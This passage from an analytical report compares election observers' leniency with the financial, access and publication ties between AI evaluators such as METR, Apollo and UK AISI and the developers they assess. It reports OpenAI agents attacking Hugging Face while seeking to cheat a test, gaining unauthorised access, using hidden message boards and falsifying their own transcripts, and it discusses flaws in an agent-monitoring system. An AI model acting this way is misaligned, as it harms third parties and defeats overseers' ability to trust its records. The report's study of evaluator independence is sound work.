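- **Stability.** Between 2002 and 2012, observers were on average 13 percentage points less likely to allege fraud if complaints of fraud had led to riots or protests after the previous election.
- **Strategic relationships.** American military aid seemed to make allegations less likely in the later period, but this result depended on a handful of elections in Egypt, Armenia and Rwanda.
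- **Foreign aid.** Observers were more likely to allege fraud in countries that received more aid, the opposite of what Kelley had found. For 2002 to 2012, the estimated chance was about 18% in a country that had received $100 million and 28% in one that had received $800 million.

The findings on aid may conflict because donors became stricter after 2004, when Kelley's data end. Kelley herself called her result on aid potentially tenuous. The set of observed elections may also distort the comparison, because observers seem more likely to attend elections in countries that receive a lot of aid.

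Western observers were also more likely to allege fraud if they had done so at the previous election. The chance rose from 11% to 25% in sub-Saharan Africa and from 26% to nearly 45% elsewhere. Dodsworth suggests that observers come to expect a certain standard from each country and then accept it. Another possibility is that the first accusation is the hardest to make, because it strains the relationship and later ones can do little further damage.

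The experts behind the V-Dem index knew what observers had said and may have adjusted their ratings to match. This would hide bias, because the ratings would agree with the observers' verdicts even when those verdicts were too kind. The experts often gave an election a low rating when Western observers had alleged no fraud, but rarely gave a high rating when observers had alleged fraud. Kelley found the same one-sided pattern by other means.

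Kenya's 2017 presidential election is a rare case in which a court reviewed an election after observers had judged it. Observers cautiously endorsed the vote. The Supreme Court did not find fraud, but it annulled the election because the process had been neither transparent nor verifiable, and so failed a basic requirement of Kenya's constitution.

### The OSCE and Russia's allies

Russia has complained about the OSCE's election reports since the late 1990s. In 2004 the presidents of Russia and eight other former Soviet states issued a joint declaration accusing the organisation of double standards. They followed it with another, the Astana Appeal, and pressed for an overhaul of how the OSCE observed elections. Mochtak and colleagues tested whether the OSCE had been harsher on these countries and found signs that it had been more lenient.

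The researchers analysed the final reports on 303 elections between 1995 and 2020, which ran to more than 8,700 pages. To measure how positive each report was, they picked ten reports as examples of high praise and ten as examples of severe criticism. A computer program then scored each word by how typical it was of one group or the other, and scored each report by the words it contained. They removed place names first so that the program could not score reports by country. They repeated the exercise with all 100 possible pairs of a positive and a negative example.

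They then compared these scores with V-Dem's ratings of the same elections. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78. The researchers fitted a curve to show how positive an OSCE report normally was for an election with a given rating, and treated any departure from the curve as possible bias.

Reports on Russia and its allies were 0.029 points more positive than expected, with a standard error of 0.010. Reports typically departed from the curve by about 0.07 points, so the effect is noticeable but not large. It appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between elections, such as the country's wealth, the aid it received, the size of the mission and whether voters were choosing a parliament or a president. The result is therefore stronger evidence against Russia's claim of harsh treatment than it is evidence of leniency.

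The choice of example reports may also have affected the scores. Nine of the ten positive examples were about parliamentary elections, compared with four of the ten negative ones, so the program may have learned to treat ordinary words about parliaments as praise. That might help explain why reports on parliamentary elections scored 0.077 points higher than expected, a much bigger effect than the one for Russia's allies. The researchers adjusted for election type, which should remove most of the problem, but the problem shows that the scores measure more than criticism. However, seven of the negative examples were about Russia's allies, which should have made other reports on those countries look harsher, if anything.

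Mochtak and colleagues call the leniency a "pushback effect". In their account, Russia's campaign failed to change the OSCE's rules but put its observers on the defensive, so they toned down their reports to avoid giving Russia further grounds for complaint. If this is right, a powerful government can gain from accusing an evaluator of bias even when the accusation is false. But the figures don't show why the reports were milder. The researchers acknowledge that observers may instead have missed problems because authoritarian governments keep finding new ways to manipulate elections.

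In the study, OSCE reports also moved closer to the experts' ratings over time. The average departure shrank by about 0.0016 points a year, or 0.04 points over 25 years, which is a lot when the average departure was 0.06. The researchers credit better methods. Larger missions also wrote more critical reports, perhaps because more observers see more irregularities, or because organisations send more people where they expect trouble.

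By contrast, Dodsworth found that Western observers were more likely to allege fraud in formerly communist countries than in elections of the same quality elsewhere. The two findings can both be true because she compared these countries with the rest of the world, while Mochtak and colleagues compared Russia's allies mostly with other European countries. She also looked at whether observers alleged fraud rather than at the wording of whole reports, and a report can allege fraud in its summary while describing it in mild terms.

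All this research measures leniency towards some countries relative to others, so it would not detect observers being equally lenient towards everyone. The engineers who repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat could detect general leniency because they could compare the reports with their own readings and a legal limit. Researchers cannot rerun an election to check the observers' verdict, and expert ratings are a weaker substitute.

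### Inviting friendly observers

Governments that expect a bad verdict from one organisation can invite another. The Commonwealth and an electoral institute in South Africa were highly critical of Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, the Economic Community of West African States praised it, and the Southern African Development Community took a position in between. Kelley describes governments seeking out the friendliest organisation and then quoting the assessment they prefer.

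Researchers call the supply of observers who will approve almost anything a shadow market. In *Zombies Ahead*, Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) define low-quality observers, also called shadow or zombie groups, as those neither willing nor able to report fraud when it occurs. They quote the scholars Christopher Walker and Alexander Cooley, who describe fake groups that praise obviously flawed elections to drown out more critical assessments.

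Zombie groups were never going to report a fault, whereas the Commonwealth's observers in Kenya, who showed progress bias, reported real faults and then gave credit for improvement. In the six stages from problem to report, a zombie group's leniency enters when the government chooses the evaluator, so improving how observers write or review their reports would not remove it.

Professional standards have not kept these groups out. In 2005 observer organisations adopted a Declaration of Principles at the United Nations to show governments and voters whom they could trust. As ACE Project explains, nobody vets the groups that sign the declaration or checks the quality of their work afterwards. A group that signs gains some of the other signatories' credibility at little risk of exposure.

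Friendly rivals also put pressure on strict observers. The OSCE stayed away when Russia obstructed one of its missions in 2008, and the Organization of American States declined an invitation from Venezuela in 2004 because it came only two weeks before the vote. Kelley approves of both decisions, but warns that when credible observers avoid the most difficult countries, friendlier ones are likely to take their place. Strict observers must therefore choose between working under poor conditions and leaving the field to observers who will not criticise, and an organisation that always goes has little power to demand better access.

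Governments choose which observers to invite, which makes it hard to know how much strict observation improves elections. In Kelley's data, the ruling party or leader lost power in 35% of elections with high-quality observers, 15% of those with only low-quality observers and 12% of those with none. The shares of elections that were of acceptable quality were 61%, 49% and 48% respectively. Strict observers may have deterred cheating, but governments that planned to cheat may also have avoided inviting them, which would produce the same pattern even if observers had no effect.

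This resembles the market for vehicle inspections, where drivers could take their cars to whichever station was most likely to pass them. Unlike with vehicle inspections, several organisations often judge the same election and publish their conclusions, so readers can compare a favourable report with a critical one and give the critical one more weight, as Kelley advises. That works only if the government admits at least one strict organisation. Governments find it hard to exclude everyone, because opposition parties, journalists and voters also see what happens. A developer with an unreleased AI model can more easily exclude a strict evaluator, and outsiders can't see the tests for themselves.

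## Money, access and other business linking AI evaluators to developers

AI evaluators need a developer's permission to test its unreleased models. Some refuse payment from developers, some ask for the market rate, and some sell them other products or services. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, API credits (free use of its models) or both, and some decline it. OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the results.

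A promise not to tie an evaluator's fee to its findings removes less pressure than it seems to. Factories in Gujarat could pressure auditors without tying fees to findings, because they could hire someone else the following year.

The table shows the ties of eight evaluators in late 2026. "Unknown" does not mean that a tie is absent.

| Evaluator | Fees from developers | Free computing | Access | Other business | Published conflict policy |
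|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None for risk assessments | Large amounts, from several developers | Unreleased models; visits to developers' offices | Small contract with the European AI Office | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Usually asks for the market rate; unknown for its OpenAI pilot | OpenAI supplies it for the pilot | Six staff inside OpenAI for four months | Tools for monitoring AI agents | Yes, in summary |
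| Transluce | None for its OpenAI pilot | OpenAI supplies it for the pilot | Staff inside OpenAI for six weeks | Earned income, from customers unknown | Yes |
| Goodfire | Unknown | Unknown | Staff inside OpenAI; internal models | Software for analysing models, which it will use on OpenAI's training runs | Unknown |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic pays | Unknown | Anthropic promises access like an employee's | Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic | Unknown |
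| Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Tests OpenAI's models for hacking ability | Unknown | Unknown |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark | Unknown | Unknown | Partnerships with government agencies | Has a funding page; conflict policy unknown |
| UK AISI | None | Unknown | Models with some safeguards switched off | OpenAI gave money to a research fund it created | Unknown |

### METR: free credits instead of fees

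METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. A developer that disliked a METR report therefore could not cut METR's salaries.

METR depends on developers for computing, as the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat in a test. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack, and reported what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

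The credits paid for the AI agents that did much of the analysis, and nobody received them as personal income. But without the credits, the researchers would have had to raise $400,000 at short notice or examine far less of the evidence.

METR also uses free credits for its general research and engineering. METR (2026) reported that an attacker who got into one of its systems used about $600,000 worth of free credits from a developer in three weeks. The theft gives some idea of how much free access METR has. Losing an allowance of that size would hurt METR, even though it doesn't count the credits as funding.

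Other organisations set similar limits. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from six companies. Having several suppliers makes it easier for AVERI to do without any one of them. FAR.AI, a research organisation, accepts money from for-profit AI developers but limits it to 10% of its annual revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*.

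Even a well-funded evaluator could not buy everything it needs. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make it by retraining it. Few organisations besides the major developers have the infrastructure to repeat these experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review them instead. The reviewers' advice changed the experiments, but the reviewers relied on evidence that OpenAI had produced.

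The best evidence that an unpaid evaluator feels pressure comes from the Hugging Face investigators. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

This comes close to the definition of selective reporting, since the researchers handled some material differently because of how developers might react. The changes may have been as minor as a milder tone, and the motive was partly public-spirited, because later investigations would benefit everyone. But readers do not know which judgement calls were affected, so they cannot correct for the effect.

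An evaluator of frontier models cannot reduce this pressure by finding more clients, because there are few frontier developers. METR names only five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. Suppose that each provided a fifth of its work and would certainly end the relationship after a harsh report. By the earlier inequality, METR would benefit from leniency towards one of them unless the chance of exposure was above 20%, even if exposure would destroy METR. Real developers are unlikely to react so severely, especially in public.

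### Evaluators that charge or sell products

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research thinks evaluators should be paid. It generally asks for fair market value, as evaluators in established industries do, until a better arrangement is available. It refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome. Apart from its fees, it accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of its evaluation.

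Some auditors in Gujarat charged too little to do the work properly, which supports the case for fair pay. But a higher fee also gives an auditor more reason to keep the client.

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI agents, and planned to offer them first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents (Apollo Research, 2026). The companies it evaluates are therefore likely customers for its products. The published summary of its conflict policy covers grants and investments but does not mention product sales.

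This tie could bias Apollo in either direction. At OpenAI it will assess, among other things, whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about how to undermine its developers. If Apollo reported that OpenAI's monitoring was weak, it might annoy OpenAI, a potential customer, but it might also convince OpenAI that it needed Apollo's tools. Apollo has put its product staff in a separate team and reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its investors.

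Transluce takes no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. In an appeal for donations, Transluce said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it wanted to turn this into a sustainable business. The appeal does not make clear how much of that revenue comes from AI developers.

The prospect of further access may matter more to Transluce than the computing resources. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot, which starts in early December, with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce expects broader and deeper access then, but the two organisations have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on the pilot while negotiating the terms of the fuller assessment.

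Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will use its own software at OpenAI to monitor training, track down unwanted behaviour and improve the models' alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions. The blogger Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire later evaluated the models it had helped improve, it would have a stake in the result, as the OSCE did in Bosnia.

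Zvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, OpenAI could offer Goodfire's owners far more than any evaluation fee. Their refusal suggests that they care about more than money, but they now know that a developer they are assessing has been interested in buying the company.

### Anthropic and Accenture

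Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty is leading the work. Anthropic promises Faculty access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and speak with staff, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

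Anthropic's fee is probably a weaker tie than the two companies' joint business group. The Accenture staff who train on Claude will presumably have more work if more businesses choose it. A finding that Anthropic had lost control of its models, or had ignored warnings about them, could discourage those businesses from choosing Claude.

Company auditors who also sell consulting to their clients raise a related concern, but a client that wanted an honest audit could promise to keep buying the consulting whatever the auditor found. If Anthropic made Accenture a similar promise, a damaging report could still reduce Accenture's income from sales to other companies.

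The effect might be small, because Accenture is a very large consultancy that does not depend on Anthropic's business, and it would risk its reputation with many other clients if it overlooked a serious danger. But doing other business with a developer can make outsiders trust an evaluator less, as happened with company auditors, and Faculty's reports will be of little use if nobody believes them.

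Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has not settled how to fund embedded evaluators, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard that Accenture would not meet.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a research organisation that publishes data on AI progress. Its FrontierMath benchmark is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI funded the benchmark, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until late.

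Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's support until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in an online discussion that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that not being more open had been a mistake. He acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, though not to a set held back for independent checks. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

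The secrecy did harm even if every score was accurate. Mathematicians could not consider OpenAI's role when deciding whether to contribute, and readers of OpenAI's result did not at first know that the company had paid for the test and seen much of it. METR's free credits may create just as strong an incentive to be lenient, but METR discloses the credits, so readers can take them into account.

Despite the funding, Epoch AI published a result that was awkward for OpenAI. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, compared with the more than 25% that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's score may still have been accurate, since the company may have used a different version of the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems. But an evaluator trying to protect its funder could have chosen not to publish the lower score.

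Epoch AI's *Our funding* describes the organisation's role as giving the public trustworthy data about AI without advocating any particular policy. Such an organisation depends heavily on its reputation, which should discourage it from hiding a tie, but Epoch AI still accepted a contract with a secrecy clause.

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund UK AISI, which does not charge developers for its tests or have to look for clients. It still depends on developers, because they decide whether it may test a model before release, when the tests can start and which safeguards to switch off.

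UK AISI needs developers' help to run some of its hacking tests. OpenAI describes an evaluation in which the institute let the company's models use the internet inside a simulated network, with the classifiers that detect and block dangerous hacking requests turned off. Leaving them on would have hidden what the models could do, so the institute could not have run the same test on the ordinary public version.

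Britain has no dedicated AI law compelling developers to provide this access, although existing regulators can apply older laws to AI. Without refusing outright, an offended developer could hand over the model a week later or leave more of the filters on, and give a technical reason. The institute would then find fewer problems next time, and the public might not notice the change.

A government has more bargaining power than a nonprofit because it can threaten to pass a law, and a developer that shut out its experts might look as if it had something to hide. But ministers may also want the developer's investment or help. Google DeepMind has described its work with UK AISI as part of a broader collaboration with the British government, so a harsh report could embarrass people outside the institute. Kelley found that election observers' sponsors created the same kind of pressure.

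Developers can also support a government institute without paying for its evaluations. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund UK AISI created for independent research, and Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer the grant. The money supports outside researchers, but it also helps a project whose success matters to the institute.

### Former colleagues and investors

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, a critical post by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, gives several examples. METR's chief executive worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director previously held senior posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. People also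 move the other way, and one Apollo Research employee left for Google DeepMind.

The post argues that such evaluators may share the developers' blind spots, want their reports to look reasonable to friends at the companies, and avoid criticising possible future employers. A commenter replied that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee because few other people have the expertise. Both may be right, since a former employee may know where a developer's problems are likely to be and still hesitate to describe them harshly. It is not possible to tell which effect is larger from a list of evaluators' past jobs.

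Financial interests are harder to trace, because former employees may still own shares that they have no duty to disclose publicly. Apollo Research's recusal rule covers such interests, and OpenAI has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors.

A funder can have a stake in a developer too. SaferAI rates AI companies on how they manage risk. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and observes the company's board meetings, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An Anthropic researcher also serves on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating methods. The article reports that SaferAI has no published conflict-of-interest policy.

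SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first among the companies it rates, but it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The ranking could reflect favouritism or better risk management, though the falling score counts against simple favouritism. Someone without these ties would have to apply the same criteria to find out whether Anthropic deserves its place.

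### Do evaluators serve the public or the companies?

The ControlAI adviser thinks evaluations do more harm than good. Bad results protect the public only if someone has to act on them, and the adviser knew of no external evaluation that had forced a developer to delay or restrict a model. Evaluators also let development continue unless they can show that a model is dangerous, whereas the adviser believes companies should first have to show that their work is safe. UK AISI says its tests are not meant to certify any system as safe.

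The post also claims that evaluators give the companies good publicity and cannot speak freely. Unnamed insiders told its author that they would lose access to the models if they publicly opposed the developers. METR's chief executive once told an interviewer that none of METR's work up to then had provided meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to raise the alarm.

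The author's own interests are relevant, since the post recommends that donors consider funding ControlAI instead. Commenters defending the evaluators pointed out that the European Union, California and New York had passed AI laws, and that a government can more easily make evaluations compulsory if competent evaluators already exist. But one of them accepted that the evaluators' fear of losing access was a better criticism than their past jobs.

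A tie does not prove that an evaluator withheld a finding. The post documents several reasons evaluators might be lenient, but it does not identify a problem that one of them found and kept quiet to please a developer. The insiders' claim is also hard to reconcile with evaluators' public criticism of the terms they work under. Transluce, for example, announced that its access at OpenAI was not comparable to an employee's and promised to list the requests OpenAI turned down.

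Evaluators could also be biased toward overstating risk. Another commenter argued that, when talking to powerful people, it is more cooperative to select information that makes them take AI risk seriously than to give them a balanced account. An evaluator who followed this advice would leave out reassuring findings. Donors who worry about catastrophe might not object, so refusing developers' money does not guarantee balanced reports.

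Evaluators defend working with developers by arguing that some evidence exists only inside the companies. Apollo Research argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing finished models could not have caught it. Someone outside OpenAI could have studied the damage at Hugging Face, but not the agents' private reasoning or most of their messages to each other.

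The same investigation suggests that evaluators can press for more without being shut out. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then invited them back after they sent it a report with unanswered questions. When they noted in a second report that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set of records. They eventually received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and the researchers raised these gaps with the company before publishing anything. It might have been less helpful under less scrutiny or after a public complaint.

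OpenAI's embedded assessments in November gave evaluators less access than they had wanted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

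OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Zvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make employees more hesitant to tell evaluators about problems.

Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although OpenAI's chief executive had promised them access like an employee's. Apollo Research wrote in September that meaningful testing required such access, but it accepted less in November. If Apollo had refused, it would have lost the chance to examine OpenAI's training records, and a less demanding evaluator might have replaced it. But accepting showed OpenAI that Apollo would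 work without the access it had called necessary.

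## What AI developers let outside evaluators publish

METR has said that nobody should regard its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as auditing, partly because confidentiality agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. By 2026, METR and other evaluators were publishing detailed reports on what they saw at AI developers. The terms on which they could publish varied widely, even between two projects that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI during the same weeks.

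The terms determine what evaluators may examine as well as what they may publish. If a developer keeps an awkward subject out of an evaluation, there will be no findings on it to redact later, so redactions show only part of the developer's influence.

### The Hugging Face investigation: scope and evidence

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI and the three investigators from METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, although a yes would shift some of the blame away from the models. The investigators found that the test had contributed, because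 many of its tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

METR and OpenAI deferred three of METR's proposed questions: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded the subjects that bear most directly on how well OpenAI had done its job: the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its investigation and planned repairs.

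OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July. It told them that the period began when an agent first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the evidence the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

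Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. In a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, he argued that the breach of OpenAI's own systems probably revealed more about the incident's seriousness and whether OpenAI was fixing its causes. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI's 38-page report covered the full two months, but in less depth. The investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims. The independent account covers about a week, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the rest.

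The investigators could read the agents' transcripts (records of each agent's actions and reasoning) only in OpenAI's offices. During the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then another 200, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete this evidence was.

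On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying it would take much longer to assemble. After a second visit, the investigators estimated that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share at about 30%, and invited them back to study a much fuller set.

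During the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which became one of the report's three main findings. If OpenAI had refused that visit, the published report would have lacked this finding even if nobody had cut anything from it. It probably helped that the investigators insisted on describing the gaps, because OpenAI then had to either supply more evidence or let them publish a report that called the evidence incomplete.

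### The Hugging Face investigation: the text

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other nonpublic information. OpenAI received three drafts and commented on each.

The private version of the report contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. A cap on the number of excerpts is a poor way to hide a particular finding if the evaluators can choose which ones to keep. But readers of a paraphrase have to trust the investigators' interpretation of reasoning that the investigators sometimes found hard to understand. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the research model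 behind about 95% of the agents.

According to a redaction statement near the top of the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report explicitly noted. METR had used a similar statement in its pilot assessment of four developers. When OpenAI wanted to remove something, the two sides looked for wording that would describe the gap without revealing the secret information. If they had failed to agree on wording for an important gap, the statement would have said so. OpenAI therefore could not make an important redaction without the report disclosing that something was missing, though readers still depend on the investigators' judgement of what was important.

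The statement covers only redactions. Wijk and colleagues also made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Some of these edits may have made the report more accurate. But moving a finding from the summary to an appendix, or replacing a harsh word with a mild one, can change what most readers conclude without removing any information.

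The investigators acknowledge relational pressure in a footnote next to the description of these edits. They write that concern about future invitations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", although they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They were unusually open about this, and an evaluator that disclosed nothing could have been under just as much pressure.

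### A private report and a public summary

METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report and that the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended.

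OpenAI again had the right to redact sensitive information, but this time the evaluators could not decide on their own what to disclose about the redactions. METR did say that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, so readers know that material is missing.

There are good reasons to keep most of such a report private. A full account of the flaws could help someone evade the monitoring, and security researchers often give a company time to fix problems before they publish. But these reasons do not justify stopping evaluators from disclosing that something was redacted. Learning only that OpenAI had removed evidence important to a conclusion would rarely help an attacker.

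OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Their warning about this matters because the public summary followed the outsiders' finding of flaws with OpenAI's own assurance that it had dealt with them.

As in METR's earlier pilot, the company may have learned a large share of the findings and the public a much smaller one. A broad summary can't show how easy the flaws were to find or whether staff should already have known about them, so it does little to help readers judge whether OpenAI had been careful. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

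The terms may differ because the subjects differ. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and another company had suffered from it, so a vague summary would have drawn complaints. Few outsiders knew enough about the monitoring system to ask for more. Evaluators may therefore have the least bargaining power over problems nobody else knows about, even though the public depends on them most for those problems.

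### Negotiations over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". The companies then had to negotiate contracts with the evaluators.

On 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person.

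The companies disputed parts of this account:

- **Anthropic** said that the description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship.
- **OpenAI** said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

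Anthropic's reply confirms that it sought control over at least some reports. OpenAI's description of its standard practice does not match the terms of the monitoring review, which the evaluators carried out before the September promises.

A developer that promises not to require approval of an evaluator's whole text can still restrict what the evaluator publishes. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. Such a contract can leave the evaluator free to state a conclusion while the developer decides how much of the supporting evidence to make public.

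The companies were also discussing whether their employees should observe embedded evaluators at work, and whether to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures could protect secrets. But staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator limited to one developer would depend more on that developer's goodwill. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, even if nobody says so.

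Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September, which more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR could publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic could request redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how it designs its models.

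METR may also describe the redactions in general terms and say publicly whether it thinks they are justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. This goes further than the redaction statement in the Hugging Face report. If an evaluator can publicly call a redaction unjustified, the developer has a reason not to request it, even though the evaluator cannot reveal what was redacted.

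So far METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three levels. Evaluators on the middle level receive less access than METR but can still publish without Anthropic's approval. Those on the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for giving more freedom to evaluators that have shown they can keep secrets, but doing so could also increase the pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms with the company. An evaluator on the lowest level needs Anthropic's approval for its current report and may hope to reach a higher level later, so it has two reasons to avoid giving offence. SecureBio's reports may not have the same protection as METR's, even though both evaluators work with Anthropic.

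On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large assessment since the October announcement. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This right is broader than the one announced in October, so the assessment may have had its own terms. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the assessment's findings depended significantly on the missing information.

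METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe at all without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

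Anthropic's reason is plausible, because explaining how a company sped up its research could help competitors do the same. But the loss to readers was large. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. The experiments with auditors suggest that unclear evidence leaves the most room for unconscious bias, and readers could not examine most of this evidence for themselves.

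METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, included a finding that Anthropic might not have welcomed. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Anthropic had the same right to redact this review, and METR stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

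### OpenAI's November agreements

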